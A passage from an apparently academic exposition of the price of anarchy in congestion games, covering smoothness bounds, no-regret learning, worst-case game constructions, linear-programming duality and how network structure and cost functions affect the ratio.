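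### Smoothness and the extension theorem

The equilibrium condition enters the proof only in step 1. Steps 3 and 4 are valid for any two outcomes, whether or not either is an equilibrium or an optimum. Roughgarden turned this observation into a definition. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), for every pair of outcomes s and s*.

If a game is (λ, μ)-smooth with μ < 1, the extension theorem shows that the bound λ/(1 − μ) holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as well as pure Nash equilibria. Every affine congestion game, for example, is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth.

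It suffices to prove this for coarse correlated equilibria, since they include the other two kinds. Let the outcome s be drawn from such an equilibrium, and write E for the expected value. No player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action, and s*_i is such an action, because it does not depend on which s is drawn. Hence

E[C_i(s)] ≤ E[C_i(s*_i, s_−i)] for every player i.

Adding up over the players and applying smoothness to each possible s gives

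E[C(s)] ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · E[C(s)],

which rearranges to the same bound as before. The smoothness inequality has to hold for every s because a coarse correlated equilibrium may put weight on outcomes that are not equilibria themselves.

A bound proved by smoothness therefore needs no separate proofs for the larger sets. The theorem also explains why the worst ratio for polynomial costs is the same for all four sets. The exact value is an upper bound for the largest set, and pure equilibria, the smallest set, attain or approach it.

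### Players who learn

The same calculation applies to players who repeat a game many times and never settle down. Let s^1, …, s^T be the outcomes of T rounds. Player i's regret in round t is

δ_i(s^t) = C_i(s^t) − C_i(s*_i, s^t_−i),

the amount they would have saved in that round by using their optimal action. It can be negative. Replacing the equilibrium condition in step 1 with this equation gives, for every round,

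C(s^t) ≤ (λ/(1 − μ)) · C(s*) + (1/(1 − μ)) · Σ δ_i(s^t).

A no-regret learning algorithm guarantees that, in the limit, a player's average cost is at most that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Several simple algorithms do this in any game. If every player uses one, the average of the last term is at most zero in the limit, so the average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum plus an error that vanishes as T grows.

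For affine costs, the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − μ) = 3/2. If each of four drivers could have saved an average of 0.1 minutes per day by always taking their route in the optimum, the average total daily travel time is at most 2.5 times the optimum plus 3/2 × 0.4 = 0.6 minutes. Individual days can exceed this bound, since it applies only to the average.

The argument also works under a weaker condition. Only the sum of the players' regrets matters, so some players may do badly if others do correspondingly well. Roughgarden reports that the method requires exactly this condition on the sum, since Nadav and Roughgarden showed that the best smoothness bound relative to a given optimum equals the worst ratio over all random outcomes that satisfy the condition.

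A guarantee that covers so many kinds of play does little to predict which kind will occur. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms whose play converges to outcomes consisting entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that always cost more than some alternative. The player could have done better in every such round, but no single action played throughout would have done better overall. These examples are consistent with the extension theorem, but they weaken the case for reading the bound as a description of sensible learners.

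### Approximate equilibria, additional players and improving moves

Suppose players switch only if doing so cuts their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Step 1 then reads C_i(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · C_i(s*_i, s_−i), and the rest of the proof leads to the bound

(1 + ε)λ / (1 − (1 + ε)μ), provided that (1 + ε)μ < 1.

With the affine constants, this bound is (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε), or about 2.89 for a tolerance of 10 per cent. (Roughgarden's worked example has 5 − 5ε in the numerator, which must be a misprint, since the bound would then fall as players became more tolerant.) These constants give no bound when ε is 2 or more. The λ and μ that give the best bound for exact equilibria may not give the best bound for approximate ones, so they have to be chosen again for each ε.

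Smoothness also lets us compare an equilibrium with an optimum that serves more players. If the optimal outcome has to accommodate ℓ copies of each player, an equilibrium of the original game has total cost at most λ/(ℓ − μ) times the optimal cost. For affine costs and ℓ = 2, this factor is (5/3)/(5/3) = 1, so the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost with twice as many players, just as in nonatomic networks. For degree d, the loads x = y = 1 require λ + μ ≥ 2^d, so this proof needs at least 2^d copies to bring the factor down to 1.

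Improving moves can take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium. Another consequence, shown by Roughgarden, is that most outcomes along the way satisfy nearly the same bound if the player with the most to gain always moves next. Call an outcome bad if its cost exceeds λ/((1 − μ)(1 − ε)) times the optimum. In a bad outcome the players' possible savings add up to at least ε(1 − μ) times the social cost, so one of the n players can save at least 1/n of that amount. The potential falls by the amount the player saves and never exceeds the social cost, so each bad outcome lowers it by a factor of at least 1 − ε(1 − μ)/n. This can happen only about n/(ε(1 − μ)) · ln(Φ_start/Φ_min) times, where Φ_start and Φ_min are the potential's initial and smallest values.

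### What refined equilibria inherit

The bounds in the table hold for all Nash equilibria, pure or mixed, so they also hold for every refinement, including perfect and proper equilibria.

A smoothness argument cannot prove that a refinement has a lower price of anarchy than the value in the table. If constants λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition for all games in the class, then λ/(1 − μ) is an upper bound for all Nash equilibria, so it cannot be lower than their exact price of anarchy. A better bound for perfect equilibria would have to use a property of perfect equilibria that other Nash equilibria lack.

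For networks of parallel links, using additional properties of pure equilibria gives a better bound than smoothness can. When each player chooses one link from the same set and costs are affine, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is exactly 4/3. No smoothness argument can prove this, because a smoothness bound also applies to mixed equilibria, and the game with four players and six resources described earlier, which belongs to this class, has a mixed equilibrium that costs 3/2 times the optimum. One known proof of 4/3 relies on the fact that the pure equilibria of these games are exactly the outcomes that minimise the potential. Other proofs use inequalities that hold at every pure equilibrium but not at every outcome.

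## Building games that attain the bound

Proving a lower bound by example requires a game whose cost functions belong to the class, an outcome that serves as the equilibrium, a check that no player can lower their cost by deviating from it alone, and another outcome with a lower social cost. The proof doesn't have to show that this other outcome is optimal, because if the optimum has an even lower social cost, the game's ratio is higher than the computed one and the lower bound still holds.

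### Three players and the ratio 5/2

The game with which Christodoulou and Koutsoupias reached 5/2 has three players and six resources, h_1, h_2, h_3 and g_1, g_2, g_3. Each resource costs its load. Indices run in a circle, so 1 follows 3. Player i has two actions:

- a short one, {h_i, g_i};
- a long one, {g_(i+1), h_(i−1), h_(i+1)}.

If all three players choose their short actions, every resource has one user. Each player then has cost 2, and the social cost is 6. No outcome has a lower social cost, because every action contains at least two resources and each adds at least 1 to the player's cost.

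If all three choose their long actions, every h has two users and every g has one. For example, players 2 and 3 are both on h_1, and player 3 is on g_1. Each player pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the social cost is 15. Player 1's only alternative is {h_1, g_1}. They would be the third user of h_1 and the second user of g_1 and pay 3 + 2 = 5, so switching gains nothing. The same holds for the other two players, so the outcome is an equilibrium, and the ratio is 15/6 = 5/2.

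A player's short action is unattractive only because the other players use its resources. If player 1 switches to it, their own cost stays at 5, player 3's cost rises to 6, and the social cost rises to 16.

Every step in the upper-bound proof holds with equality in this game. The players' costs after the three hypothetical switches add up to 15. Regrouping them by resource gives 3 · 3 + 3 · 2 = 15, and the bound from the smoothness inequality is (5/3) · 6 + (1/3) · 15 = 15. In the first example, with four drivers and two roads, the total rose from 16 to 25.3 over the same steps.

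An independent construction from the same year also reaches 5/2, on a small road network. Piliouras and colleagues analyse both constructions. The network has three junctions, A, B and C. The roads from A to B, A to C, B to C and C to B each have a cost equal to their load, and the roads from B to A and from C to A are free. Each of the four drivers can take a direct road or a detour through the third junction.

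| Driver | Trip | Detour | Cost if all take detours | Cost of switching to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | A–C–B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | A to C | A–B–C | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | B to C | B–A–C | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | C to B | C–A–B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The detours cost 10 in total, and the direct roads cost 4. The drivers' costs differ from one another, unlike in the three-player game, but the loads follow the same pattern. Half of the roads with a nonzero cost have two users at equilibrium and one at the optimum, and the other half have one user in both outcomes.

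### Four players with quadratic costs

The upper bound for quadratic costs is 115/12, and a four-player game attains it. Each player i has two resources, h_i with cost x² and g_i with cost 11x². Player i's short action is {h_i, g_i}. The long action consists of the next three h's and the next two g's in cyclic order, so player 1's long action is {h_2, h_3, h_4, g_2, g_3}.

| Situation | Users of each h | Users of each g | Cost to a player |
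|---|---|---|---|
| All choose short actions | 1 | 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| All choose long actions | 3 | 2 | 3 · 9 + 2 · 44 = 115 |
| One player switches from long to short | 4 on their own h | 3 on their own g | 16 + 99 = 115 |

Staying and switching both cost 115, so the long actions form an equilibrium. The ratio is 460/48 = 115/12.

The factor 11 makes the long action and switching cost the same. In a game with only the h's, the long action would cost 27 and switching would cost 16, so the players would switch. In a game with only the g's, now with cost x², the long action would cost 8 and switching would cost 9, so the players would stay, but the ratio would be only 8. Each h therefore favors switching by 11 and each g of cost x² favors staying by 1, so eleven such g's offset one h. Roughgarden shows that worst cases generally need two circles of resources for this reason, one that players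 would rather leave and one where they would rather stay.

The large coefficient is convenient but unnecessary, because Roughgarden's construction can replace each resource of cost 11x² with eleven resources of cost x² that always appear together in an action. The game then has 48 resources, all with the same cost function, and every player's costs stay the same.

### Why two actions per player are enough

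Both circular games give each player only two actions, and allowing more actions cannot raise the worst-case price of anarchy. In any congestion game with an equilibrium s and an optimal outcome s*, we can delete all of each player's actions except those used in s and s*. The outcome s is still an equilibrium because players have fewer ways to deviate, and s* is still optimal because the deletion creates no new outcomes. Their costs are unchanged, so the smaller game's price of anarchy is at least the ratio of the cost of s to the cost of s*. Hill and colleagues use this reduction even when resources carry tolls.

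The reduction requires the game to stay in its class after the deletion. Symmetric games do not stay symmetric, because the players end up with different pairs of actions. This is consistent with their lower price of anarchy, such as 13/7 instead of 5/2 for three players with affine costs. Which actions are necessary also depends on the equilibrium concept. When two players move one after the other, *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) also includes the second player's best reply to the first player's optimal action.

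### A linear program over types of resource

With two actions per player, a resource matters only through its cost function and its set of users in each outcome. Each player may use it at equilibrium only, at the optimum only, in both outcomes or in neither. If two resources have the same pattern of users, we can merge them by adding their cost functions without changing any player's cost in any outcome. A game with n players therefore needs at most 4^n − 1 resources, not counting those that nobody uses. This limit is 63 for three players and more than a million for ten.

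The remaining unknowns are the coefficients of the cost functions on each pattern. Social costs and players' costs are linear in these coefficients, so the search for a worst case is a linear program. In the version that Hill and colleagues give for the ordinary price of anarchy, one minimises the social cost of the optimal outcome under three conditions:

- the social cost of the equilibrium is 1;
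- for every player, staying costs no more than switching to the optimal action;
- no coefficient is negative.

The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the minimum. Fixing the equilibrium's cost at 1 loses no generality, because scaling all costs by the same positive number changes neither the equilibria nor the ratio. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) uses a similar method for players who ignore small gains. It fixes the two outcomes, then looks for the cost coefficients that maximize the ratio.

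A game with only ten players has a million patterns per cost function, which is too many. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) keep only three numbers for each resource in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*: the number x of its users at equilibrium, the number y at the optimum, and the number z of players who use it in both. Which players use the resource does not matter, because in a game with n players we can replace it with a circle of n copies and shift the players by one place from each copy to the next. Every player then occupies every position once, so all players have the same costs and the n equilibrium conditions reduce to one.

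For games whose costs are all multiples of one function c, let θ(x, y, z) be the total coefficient on resources of type (x, y, z). The program is then to

minimise Σ θ(x, y, z) · y · c(y)

subject to

Σ θ(x, y, z) · [ (x − z) · c(x) − (y − z) · c(x + 1) ] ≤ 0,

Σ θ(x, y, z) · x · c(x) = 1, and every θ(x, y, z) ≥ 0.

The expression in square brackets is a resource's contribution to the total saving if each player considers switching alone. The x − z players who would leave the resource each save c(x), and the y − z players who would join it each incur a cost of c(x + 1). The z players who would keep using it have the same cost as before. If the class has several basic cost functions, such as 1, x and x², each has its own set of coefficients.

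### The dual is the smoothness inequality

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose best value equals that of the first whenever the first has an optimal solution. The dual has one unknown for each condition of the original program and one condition for each of its unknowns. In this case it has two unknowns, ρ and ν, with ν ≥ 0. The task is to maximise ρ subject to

y · c(y) + ν · [ (x − z) · c(x) − (y − z) · c(x + 1) ] ≥ ρ · x · c(x) for every type (x, y, z).

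When z = 0, this is the single-resource smoothness inequality in the linear form introduced with the upper-bound proof, with ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 − μ)/λ. For quadratic costs, ν = 19/115 and ρ = 12/115.

The two programs bound each other. Let θ be any coefficients that satisfy the first program, and let ν and ρ be any values that satisfy the second. If we multiply the dual condition for each type by its θ and add the results, the bracketed terms sum to at most zero and the right-hand side sums to ρ, so the optimal outcome has cost at least ρ. Any permitted θ therefore describes a game that gives a lower bound on the price of anarchy, and any permitted ν and ρ give an upper bound.

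The best upper bound from a smoothness proof equals the best lower bound from constructed games, so smoothness proofs give the exact price of anarchy for this class. Chandan and colleagues prove this for a broader model, in which players' costs may include tolls and the smoothness inequality has to be modified.

### Reading the game off the tight inequalities

Duality also shows which resources a worst case contains, because a type can have a positive coefficient in an optimal solution only if its dual condition holds with equality. For costs of x² and enough players, equality holds only at y = 1 with x = 2 or x = 3, apart from types that contribute nothing. These are the loads of the g's and the h's, respectively, in the four-player game. The first program's conditions then determine their proportions. An h contributes 27 − 16 = 11 to the bracketed sum and a g of cost x² contributes 8 −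 9 = −1, so the sum is zero when the g's have eleven times the coefficient of the h's.

The same calculation works for every degree d. The upper-bound proof identified two equilibrium loads that matter, k and k + 1, where k is the integer part of the root Φ_d. Take k + 2 players, and let player i own h_i with cost a·x^d and g_i with cost b·x^d, where

a = (k + 1)^d − k^(d+1) and b = (k + 1)^(d+1) − (k + 2)^d.

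The short action is {h_i, g_i}, and the long action consists of the next k + 1 h's and the next k g's. When everyone chooses the long action, a player's cost is a·(k + 1)^(d+1) + b·k^(d+1), and switching to the short action would make it a·(k + 2)^d + b·(k + 1)^d. These totals are equal because switching lowers the player's cost on the h's by a·b and raises it on the g's by a·b.

| Degree | Players | Coefficient a of the h's | Coefficient b of the g's | Each player's cost, long actions | Each player's cost, short actions |
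|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 115 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 1,163 | 28 |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 399 | 110,269 | 412 |
| 5 | 5 | 295 | 971 | 1,916,179 | 1,266 |

Dividing the last two columns gives the exact values found earlier. Aland et al.'s formula is the same fraction, with a player's cost in the bad equilibrium as the numerator and their cost at the optimum, a + b, as the denominator. So for every degree some game attains the price of anarchy, and for the first five degrees at most five players are enough.

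Adding players does not change the value. With a hundred players and a hundred resources of each kind, the same rule for the long action produces the same loads and costs.

### Indifferent players

In both circular games, every player is indifferent between the long and the short action, as players must be in any game that attains the bound. Setting the bracketed sum to zero imposed this condition. A ratio just below the bound does not require an exact tie. If each g in the four-player game costs 1 per cent more, staying costs 115.88 and switching costs 115.99, so players strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio falls only from 9.58 to about 9.57.

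### Games with very few players

The construction needs at least k + 2 players. For example, a resource with two users at equilibrium and a different user at the optimum requires three players. With only two, the player who uses the resource at the optimum already uses it at equilibrium, so switching adds nothing to its load. Tracking z accounts for such overlaps. Chandan and colleagues compare their program with an earlier one by Vittorio Bilò that tracks only x and y. For two players with affine costs, the earlier program gives an upper bound of 2.5, while the exact value is 2.

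A game with four resources, each with cost equal to its load, attains this value. Player 1 chooses between {h_1} and {h_2, r_1}, and player 2 between {h_2} and {h_1, r_2}, so only player i can use r_i. If both choose their two-resource action, each has cost 2. A player who switched alone would still have cost 2, because the other player already uses the resource they would switch to. If both choose their single-resource action, each has cost 1.

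A private resource also gives the worst case for three players with quadratic costs. Let every resource have cost x², and let each player choose between their own g and a longer action that uses the other two g's and a private resource. If everyone takes the longer action, each player's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. A player who switched would be the third user of their own g, also at a cost of 9. At the optimum each player's cost is 1, so the ratio is 9. No such game with three players has a higher ratio, because ν = ρ = 1/9 satisfies every condition of the dual. The fourth player therefore raises the worst ratio from 9 to 115/12, and further players do not raise it.

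For other cost functions, it is usually easier to solve the program by computer, and Paccagnan and colleagues cite MATLAB and Python packages that compute the price of anarchy. Readers can still check the lower bound by hand, because the solution lists the types of resource and their coefficients. They can use these to write down the game and compare the cost of staying with the cost of switching.

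## How the ratio depends on cost functions and network structure

The exact values derived so far, from 5/2 for affine costs to 1,514 for degree 5, hold for a finite number of equally large players with any sets of available actions, and for cost polynomials without negative coefficients. The right bound for a model depends on whether a single user noticeably affects a resource, whether all users are equally large and share the same options, the network's shape, and how fast costs rise with load.

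| Model | Affine costs | Degree 4 | Growth with degree d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonatomic, any network | 4/3 | 2.15 | d/ln d |
| Equal players, any actions | 5/2 | 267.6 | (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Weighted players, any actions | 2.618 | 277.0 | (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Equal players who share the same actions | 5/2 (limit) | 267.6 (limit) | (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| The same, on a series-parallel network | between 27/19 and 2 | at most 31 | between 2^d/d and 2^(d+1) |
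| The same, on parallel links | 4/3 | 2.15 | d/ln d |
| Fixed network, many small users, demand growing without limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Players too small to affect the load

In a nonatomic game, a driver who switches to a road with load x pays c(x) there. In an atomic game the driver pays c(x + 1), because their own arrival counts. The smoothness condition for nonatomic games therefore has no "+ 1":

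y · c(x) ≤ λ · y · c(y) + μ · x · c(x), for all real x, y ≥ 0.

For c(x) = x, the constants λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 work, because y² − xy + x²/4 is the square of y − x/2. The bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. For c(x) = x^d one can keep λ = 1 and take for μ the largest value of t − t^(d+1), where t = y/x. This gives

1 / (1 − d · (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)),

which is 1.626 for degree 2, 1.896 for degree 3 and 2.151 for degree 4.

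Pigou's two-road network attains all of these values. One unit of traffic chooses between a road with cost 1 and a road with cost x^d, where x is the amount of traffic on the second road. At equilibrium all traffic takes the second road, and the total cost is 1. For degree 4, the optimum sends only 67 per cent of the traffic there, at a total cost of 0.465. Since two roads give the worst case, a more complicated network cannot increase the ratio.

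Pigou's example is unusual because one of its roads takes no time when empty. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) allow drivers only those routes whose travel time without traffic is at most 1 + θ times that of the fastest route. In mobility data from Singapore, they found θ below 1 for close to 80 per cent of commuters. With θ = 1, the worst ratio for degree 4 falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the routes have no junctions in common. For affine costs, the corresponding values are 1.21 and 1.14. Adding one minute to each of Pigou's roads, so that their costs are 1 + x and 2, gives the ratio of 1.14. The equilibrium costs 2 and an even split costs 7/4, so the ratio is 8/7.

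The ratio also depends on constant terms. If every cost is a multiple of the same power x^d, the nonatomic ratio is exactly 1. A resource with cost a·x^d contributes a·x^(d+1) to the social cost and a·x^(d+1)/(d + 1) to the potential, so the same traffic pattern minimises both. If costs may combine degrees 1 to 4 but have no constant term, the worst ratio is 1.17, according to Benita and colleagues.

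### Growing demand on a fixed network

When demand grows on a fixed network, the highest powers in the cost functions outweigh the other terms, and each user has less effect on the load. Both changes push the ratio towards 1. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* proves this for polynomials of equal degree, provided that the largest user's demand, d_max, becomes negligible relative to total demand, T. The ratio for pure equilibria exceeds 1 by O(1/T + √(d_max/T)).

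The three-player game that attains 5/2 shows why the users have to be small. If each player is replaced by m players with the same two actions, and all of them choose their long actions, each h has 2m users, each g has m, and every player's cost is 5m. A player who switched alone would have a cost of (2m + 1) + (m + 1) = 3m + 2. For m = 1 both costs are 5, but for m = 2 the cost is 10 for staying and 8 for switching, so the outcome is no longer an equilibrium. If there are instead three players with m units of traffic each, the cost per unit is 5m for both staying and switching, and the ratio is 5/2 however large m becomes, because each player still controls a third of the demand.

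With polynomials of different degrees, the ratio also tends to 1 if users' sizes stay below a fixed limit, but the proven rate is slower. For pure equilibria it is of order T^(−1/(2β)), where β is the highest degree, provided that each origin–destination pair's share of the demand does not vanish. The ratio converges faster in the first example, where the two roads have costs 4 and x. With n ≥ 4 drivers, the worst equilibrium has total cost 4n and the optimum 4n − 4, so the ratio is n/(n − 1), which falls from 4/3 with four drivers to 1.01 with a hundred.

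The price of anarchy for the class of all affine games is still 5/2, because the circular game with a hundred players has at most two users on each resource at the bad equilibrium. To argue for a ratio near 1, a modeller has to show that many users share each important resource, not just that the population is large.

### Players of different sizes

If players have weights, the load of a resource is the total weight of its users and can be any positive number. Take a player of weight 1 and cost x^d. The smoothness condition then requires

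(x + 1)^d ≤ λ + μ · x^(d+1), for all real x ≥ 0.

At the root Φ_d both powers equal Φ_d^(d+1), so the condition becomes λ/(1 − μ) ≥ Φ_d^(d+1). No smoothness proof can give a smaller upper bound, and we get exactly this bound by choosing λ and μ so that the two sides touch at Φ_d. The exact price of anarchy for weighted players is therefore Φ_d^(d+1).

| Degree | Equal players | Weighted players |
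|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 9.583 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 47.82 |
| 4 | 267.6 | 277.0 |

Players of equal weight can only mix resources at the integer loads on either side of Φ_d, but this changes the ratio by at most about 15 per cent at these degrees.

Weights matter far more on parallel links. With equal players and affine costs, the ratio is at most 4/3 for pure equilibria, but Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that it can come arbitrarily close to 2.618 with weighted players. They arrange the links in levels. At equilibrium each link carries α players, and at the optimum each of these players has a link on the next level to themselves. From one level to the next, the players' weights shrink by a factor of α/Φ_d, and the cost coefficients change so that every player is indifferent between their two links. Except on the first and last levels, each link's equilibrium load is Φ_d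 times its optimal load, so it contributes Φ_d^(d+1) times as much to the social cost at equilibrium as at the optimum.

With k levels of players, the game's ratio is kΦ_d^(d+1)/(k − 1 + Φ_d^(d+1)). For affine costs this is 2.25 with ten levels and 2.58 with a hundred. The smallest α that the construction allows is 7, so ten levels require about 330 million players, and the heaviest weighs about 530,000 times as much as the lightest. The game proves the bound, but a real server farm is unlikely to have so many players with such unequal weights.

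Small differences in weight can be harmful too, so it is not safe to treat players of nearly equal weight as identical. For two players with affine costs, *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* gives the exact ratio for every pair of weights, and some of the worst cases have nearly equal weights.

### A common origin and destination

For affine costs, the ratio of symmetric games with n players is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), which approaches the asymmetric value of 5/2 as n grows, even for routing through a network. Bhawalkar and colleagues showed that the ratio of symmetric games approaches the asymmetric value for every set of cost functions. In their symmetric games, each player's bad action takes an equal share of the resources from every player's good action. All the good actions are therefore equally crowded, so a player gains nothing from being able to switch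 to another player's good action instead of their own.

Their games need not be road networks. Hao and Michini, in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, therefore built a network with one origin and one destination. It has many parallel rows of roads, with zero-cost links from each row to the next. At the optimum, every player stays in their own row. At equilibrium, every player uses k consecutive roads in one row, then moves to the next row and does the same until they have used every row, where k is the integer part of Φ_d. Away from the ends of the rows, each road has cost x^d and k users, so a player's cost per row is k · k^d = k^(d+1). Another road at the same stage would have cost (k + 1)^d, which is at least k^(d+1) because k does not exceed Φ_d. As the number of rows grows, the ratio tends to k^(d+1).

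The price of anarchy thus still grows at the rate (d/ln d)^(d+1) when all players share the same origin and destination. For a particular degree, k^(d+1) can be far below the exact value for asymmetric games. At degree 3 it is 16, compared with 41.5 for asymmetric games, while at degree 4 it is 243, compared with 267.6.

The ratio is much lower on series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. Hao and Michini proved that the price of anarchy on these networks is at most 2^(d+1) − 1 when all players have the same origin and destination. Their proof first assumes that some route has more users on each of its roads at the optimum than at equilibrium.

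1. The player with the highest cost at equilibrium pays at least the average and would not gain by switching to this route. At the optimal loads, which are at least one higher than the equilibrium loads, the route therefore costs at least the average equilibrium cost.
2. Take the optimum and move one player from this route to any other route in use. The total cost cannot fall. The departure saves at least the cost of the first route, so the arrival must add at least the average equilibrium cost.
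3. An extra user on a road with load x adds (x + 1)·c(x + 1) − x·c(x) to the social cost. For polynomials of degree d this is at most 2^(d+1) − 1 times c(x), and c(x) = x^d reaches that factor at x = 1. Every route in use at the optimum therefore costs at least 1/(2^(d+1) − 1) of the average equilibrium cost. Adding up over the players gives the bound.

In a series-parallel network, the two outcomes differ only within separate subnetworks, each with a route of the required kind between its two ends, so the argument applies to each subnetwork. In a general network, the differences can interlock, as they do in the network with rows.

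The bound is 7 for degree 2 and 31 for degree 4, compared with general values of 9.58 and 267.6. For affine costs it is 3, which is weaker than the general bound of 5/2. An earlier argument by Hao and Michini lowers the affine bound to 2, and the ratio in the worst known games approaches 27/19, or about 1.42. The ratio is exponential for high degrees, since Hao and Michini also construct games in which it grows at least like 2^d/d.

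Joining networks end to end causes this growth. If at least one of the two parts in every such join is a single road, the network is extension-parallel and the worst ratio is only that of nonatomic games, which is of order d/ln d. The worst ratio therefore depends on the network's structure even when all players have the same origin and destination. Hao and Michini leave open what happens on series-parallel networks when players have different origins and destinations.

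All these figures change if social cost is defined as the largest cost to any single player. The bound for series-parallel networks becomes 2^(2d+1) − 2^d, and the ratio on extension-parallel networks falls to 1.

### Costs that outgrow every polynomial

The price of anarchy has no finite bound if the degree of the polynomials is unlimited. It is also unbounded for a single cost function that grows faster than every polynomial. One example has three groups of m players and three resources with cost 2^x, one belonging to each group. Each player can use either their group's resource or both of the other two.

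If everybody uses two resources, each resource has 2m users and each player's cost is 2 · 2^(2m). A player who switched to their own resource would find 2m + 1 users there and have the same cost, 2^(2m+1), so the outcome is an equilibrium. If everybody uses their own resource instead, each player's cost is 2^m. The ratio is therefore at least 2^(m+1), or 2,048 with thirty players.

Adding players eliminated the bad equilibrium in the affine game above, but with a cost of 2^x it makes the equilibrium worse, because each extra user doubles the cost at any load. With polynomial costs, one extra user raises the cost by a smaller proportion as the load grows.

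In *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games with Superpolynomial Latency*, Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013) proved that the ratio is unbounded for a large family of superpolynomial cost functions, even when the number of resources is fixed. The family includes x^(log x), for which the relative effect of one extra user fades as the load grows. This function behaves like a polynomial whose degree keeps rising with the load, so no bound for a fixed degree covers it. For costs of the form e^((ln x)^(1+ε)), where x is the load, their lower bound on the ratio grows only like (ln x)^ε.

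### Affine costs with a negative intercept

The ratio can be unbounded even when costs don't grow fast. In the two-player game by Piliouras and colleagues, the ratio w can be arbitrarily large, although the costs are all affine, with negative constant terms. The game uses the same four resources as the conversion of a two-player potential game into a congestion game. Player 1's action A is {AA, AB} and B is {BA, BB}, while player 2's action A is {AA, BA} and B is {AB, BB}, so in each outcome the players share only the resource named after it.

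The example has two parameters, w and δ, with 0 < 2δ < 1 < w. Each resource costs δ at load 1, and its cost at load 2 gives the players the required total costs. With w = 10 and δ = 0.25, the resources are as follows.

| Resource | Cost at load 1 | Cost at load 2 | Formula | Cost to each player in that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 10.75 | 10.5x − 10.25 | 11 |
| AB | 0.25 | 9.75 | 9.5x − 9.25 | 10 |
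| BA | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5x − 0.25 | 1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 10.75 | 10.5x − 10.25 | 11 |

The costs of the two equilibria, AB and BA, differ by a factor of 10, although every resource's cost is positive and rises with load.

In a second example, each player picks one of two resources, each of which costs ε² for one user and ε for two, with ε small so that the slope is small. If both players toss a coin, the ratio is (1 + ε)/(2ε), which is 5.5 for ε = 0.1. The small slope alone does not explain this ratio, since dividing all the costs in the first example by a thousand also makes its slopes small but leaves the ratio at 10. The important quantity is the factor by which one more user multiplies a cost, which is 39 for resource AB and at most 2 for an affine cost with nonnegative coefficients.

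The failure is gradual. Suppose that a cost ax + a_0 may have a negative constant term, but never below −b times its slope, with b between 0 and 1. The calculation with two critical loads that gave 5/2 now gives

(5 − 4b + b²) / ((1 − b)(2 − b)).

The bound is 2.5 for b = 0, 2.70 for b = 0.1, 4.33 for b = 0.5 and 20.1 for b = 0.9, and it grows without bound as b approaches 1. The three-player game still attains it if each h has cost x − b and each g has cost (1 − b)(x − b). The machine that needs a second to reset has cost 2x − 1, which corresponds to b = 0.5, so the bound for such machines is 13/3 instead of 5/2.

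### Adding a constant to every cost

A fixed cost that players incur whatever they do leaves their choices unchanged but lowers the ratio, because it adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, as in the example of two roads with ten extra minutes. In the three-player game, each player's cost is 5 at equilibrium and 2 at the optimum. With a fixed cost of f per player, the ratio is (5 + f)/(2 + f), which is 2 for f = 1 and 1.25 for f = 10. Subtracting 1.9 from each player's cost instead raises the ratio to 3.1/0.1 = 31.

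The charge must be the same for all of a player's actions. Adding 1 to the cost of every resource in this game would raise the long action's cost by 3 and the short action's by 2, and players would switch. In the two-player example, every action uses two resources, so adding 10.25 to the cost of each resource raises each player's cost by 20.5 in every outcome. This removes all the negative constant terms, so the game now belongs to the class that the standard theorem covers. The equilibria stay the same, but the ratio falls from 10 to 30.5/21.5, or about 1.42.

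### For and against the nonnegativity condition

Piliouras and colleagues object that players do not respond to such constants, and also that requiring nonnegative coefficients is impractical. Analysts usually estimate cost curves from data, and the best fit often has negative coefficients. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients that must all be nonnegative, so the condition excludes more reasonable curves as the model becomes more flexible. Some numerically stable regression methods build the curve from polynomials such as 2x² − 1, which themselves have negative coefficients.

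The objection about incentives is correct but has narrower implications than it seems to. The price of anarchy compares costs that people incur, and a planner who wants to know how many hours of driving a toll could save needs to know those costs as well as the incentives. But if costs have no true zero, restricting the signs of the coefficients does not make the ratio meaningful.

Some restriction on the cost functions is unavoidable if the price of anarchy is to be finite. Setting y = x in the smoothness condition gives c(x + 1) ≤ (λ + μ) · c(x), and λ + μ is at most λ/(1 − μ) when costs do not fall with load. Because the smoothness bound is exact for every set of cost functions, the price of anarchy of a class is at least the largest factor by which one more user can raise a cost. Requiring nonnegative coefficients keeps this factor at or below 2^d. This requirement is a simple way to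 secure a finite bound, and it is often realistic for travel times that start from a positive free-flow time.

Nonnegative coefficients are sufficient for the bound but not necessary. For example, x² − x + 1 has a negative coefficient but satisfies the smoothness inequality with the constants for quadratic costs, so the bound of 115/12 still applies. For a fitted curve c with negative coefficients, one can compute c(x + 1)/c(x) over the relevant loads to get a lower bound on the price of anarchy, and then solve the linear program for λ and μ using c instead of the powers of x.

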